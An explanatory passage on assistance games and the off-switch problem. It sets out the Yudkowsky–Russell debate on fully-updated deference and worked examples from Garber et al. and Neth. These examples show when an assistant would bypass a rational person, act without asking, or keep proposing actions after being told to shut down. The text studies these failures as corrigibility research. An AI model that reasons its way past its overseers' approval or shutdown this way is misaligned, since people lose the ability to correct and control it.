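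If the true reward is among the hypotheses, the loss of deference may do little harm, since the system ends up pursuing what people want. The loss is dangerous when the prior leads the system to the wrong answer. For example, the delivery robot with the original prior becomes more certain that θ = 0.5 as the user tells it more, so it has less and less reason to defer.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Russell replied that Yudkowsky's argument requires a system to be certain of a very bad goal, which can happen only if its prior gives every better goal zero probability. Yudkowsky answered that certainty isn't necessary, because the system stops learning when it expects further evidence not to be worth gathering, and it can foresee that point. He expects that any learning rule people currently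 know how to write would then leave the system far from human values.

Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true reward but includes one so close that maximising it gives people at least 99.9% of the possible benefit. He thought such a system would probably still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. This is a good answer if maximising the close reward leads to nearly the best behaviour. But a designer can observe only how well a reward function predicts answers, and Tien and colleagues trained robots that failed badly on learned rewards, even though those rewards predicted more than 90% of comparisons correctly.

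The disagreement is therefore about whether a system's model of people can be wrong in a way that evidence won't correct, as Astral Codex Ten concludes. One commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly says that irrational people are mostly not a problem if the robot knows exactly how they are irrational and its prior has enough support, but they become one when the model of people or the prior is wrong. Russell's condition fails for the delivery robot, which after a few dozen answers reaches the state Yudkowsky describes.

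### Reasons not to defer even with a good prior

Later work finds that a robot may decline to defer even if its prior is correct. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider a person and an assistant who each know something the other doesn't. The person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether its code suits the older or the newer version. All four combinations are equally likely.

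| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or giving the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

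*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes other assumptions. If the game has 100 rounds and the person tells the robot to shut down after its first proposal, the robot learns that this action was bad, but another might be good, so it waits and proposes something else instead of shutting down. If each question carries a penalty, the robot will sometimes act without asking. These failures are fairly mild, since the robot usually pauses or asks again and seldom carries out the plan the person rejected.

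Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a little human error can remove the incentive to ask. Suppose the hotel assistant believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if the answer is always right. If more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading, the assistant does better by booking without asking. Asking may still be worthwhile, but only if the assistant is free to ignore the answer.

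Whether an assistant should suspect that a refusal is a mistake depends on its prior. The suspicion is reasonable if the assistant has good reason to expect approval, but an assistant with a strange prior will have the same suspicion when the refusal is correct. Neth argues that specifying a suitable prior is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward function, which the off-switch approach was supposed to avoid.

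Some ways of guarding against a wrong prior make deference even less certain. The off-switch argument depends on free information never making a decision worse on average, which holds for a robot that maximises expected reward under one prior and always updates by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that agents may prefer not to receive free information if they give extra weight to bad outcomes or use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A robot that uses a class of priors to guard against misleading demonstrations may therefore have a reason not to ask the person who could correct it.
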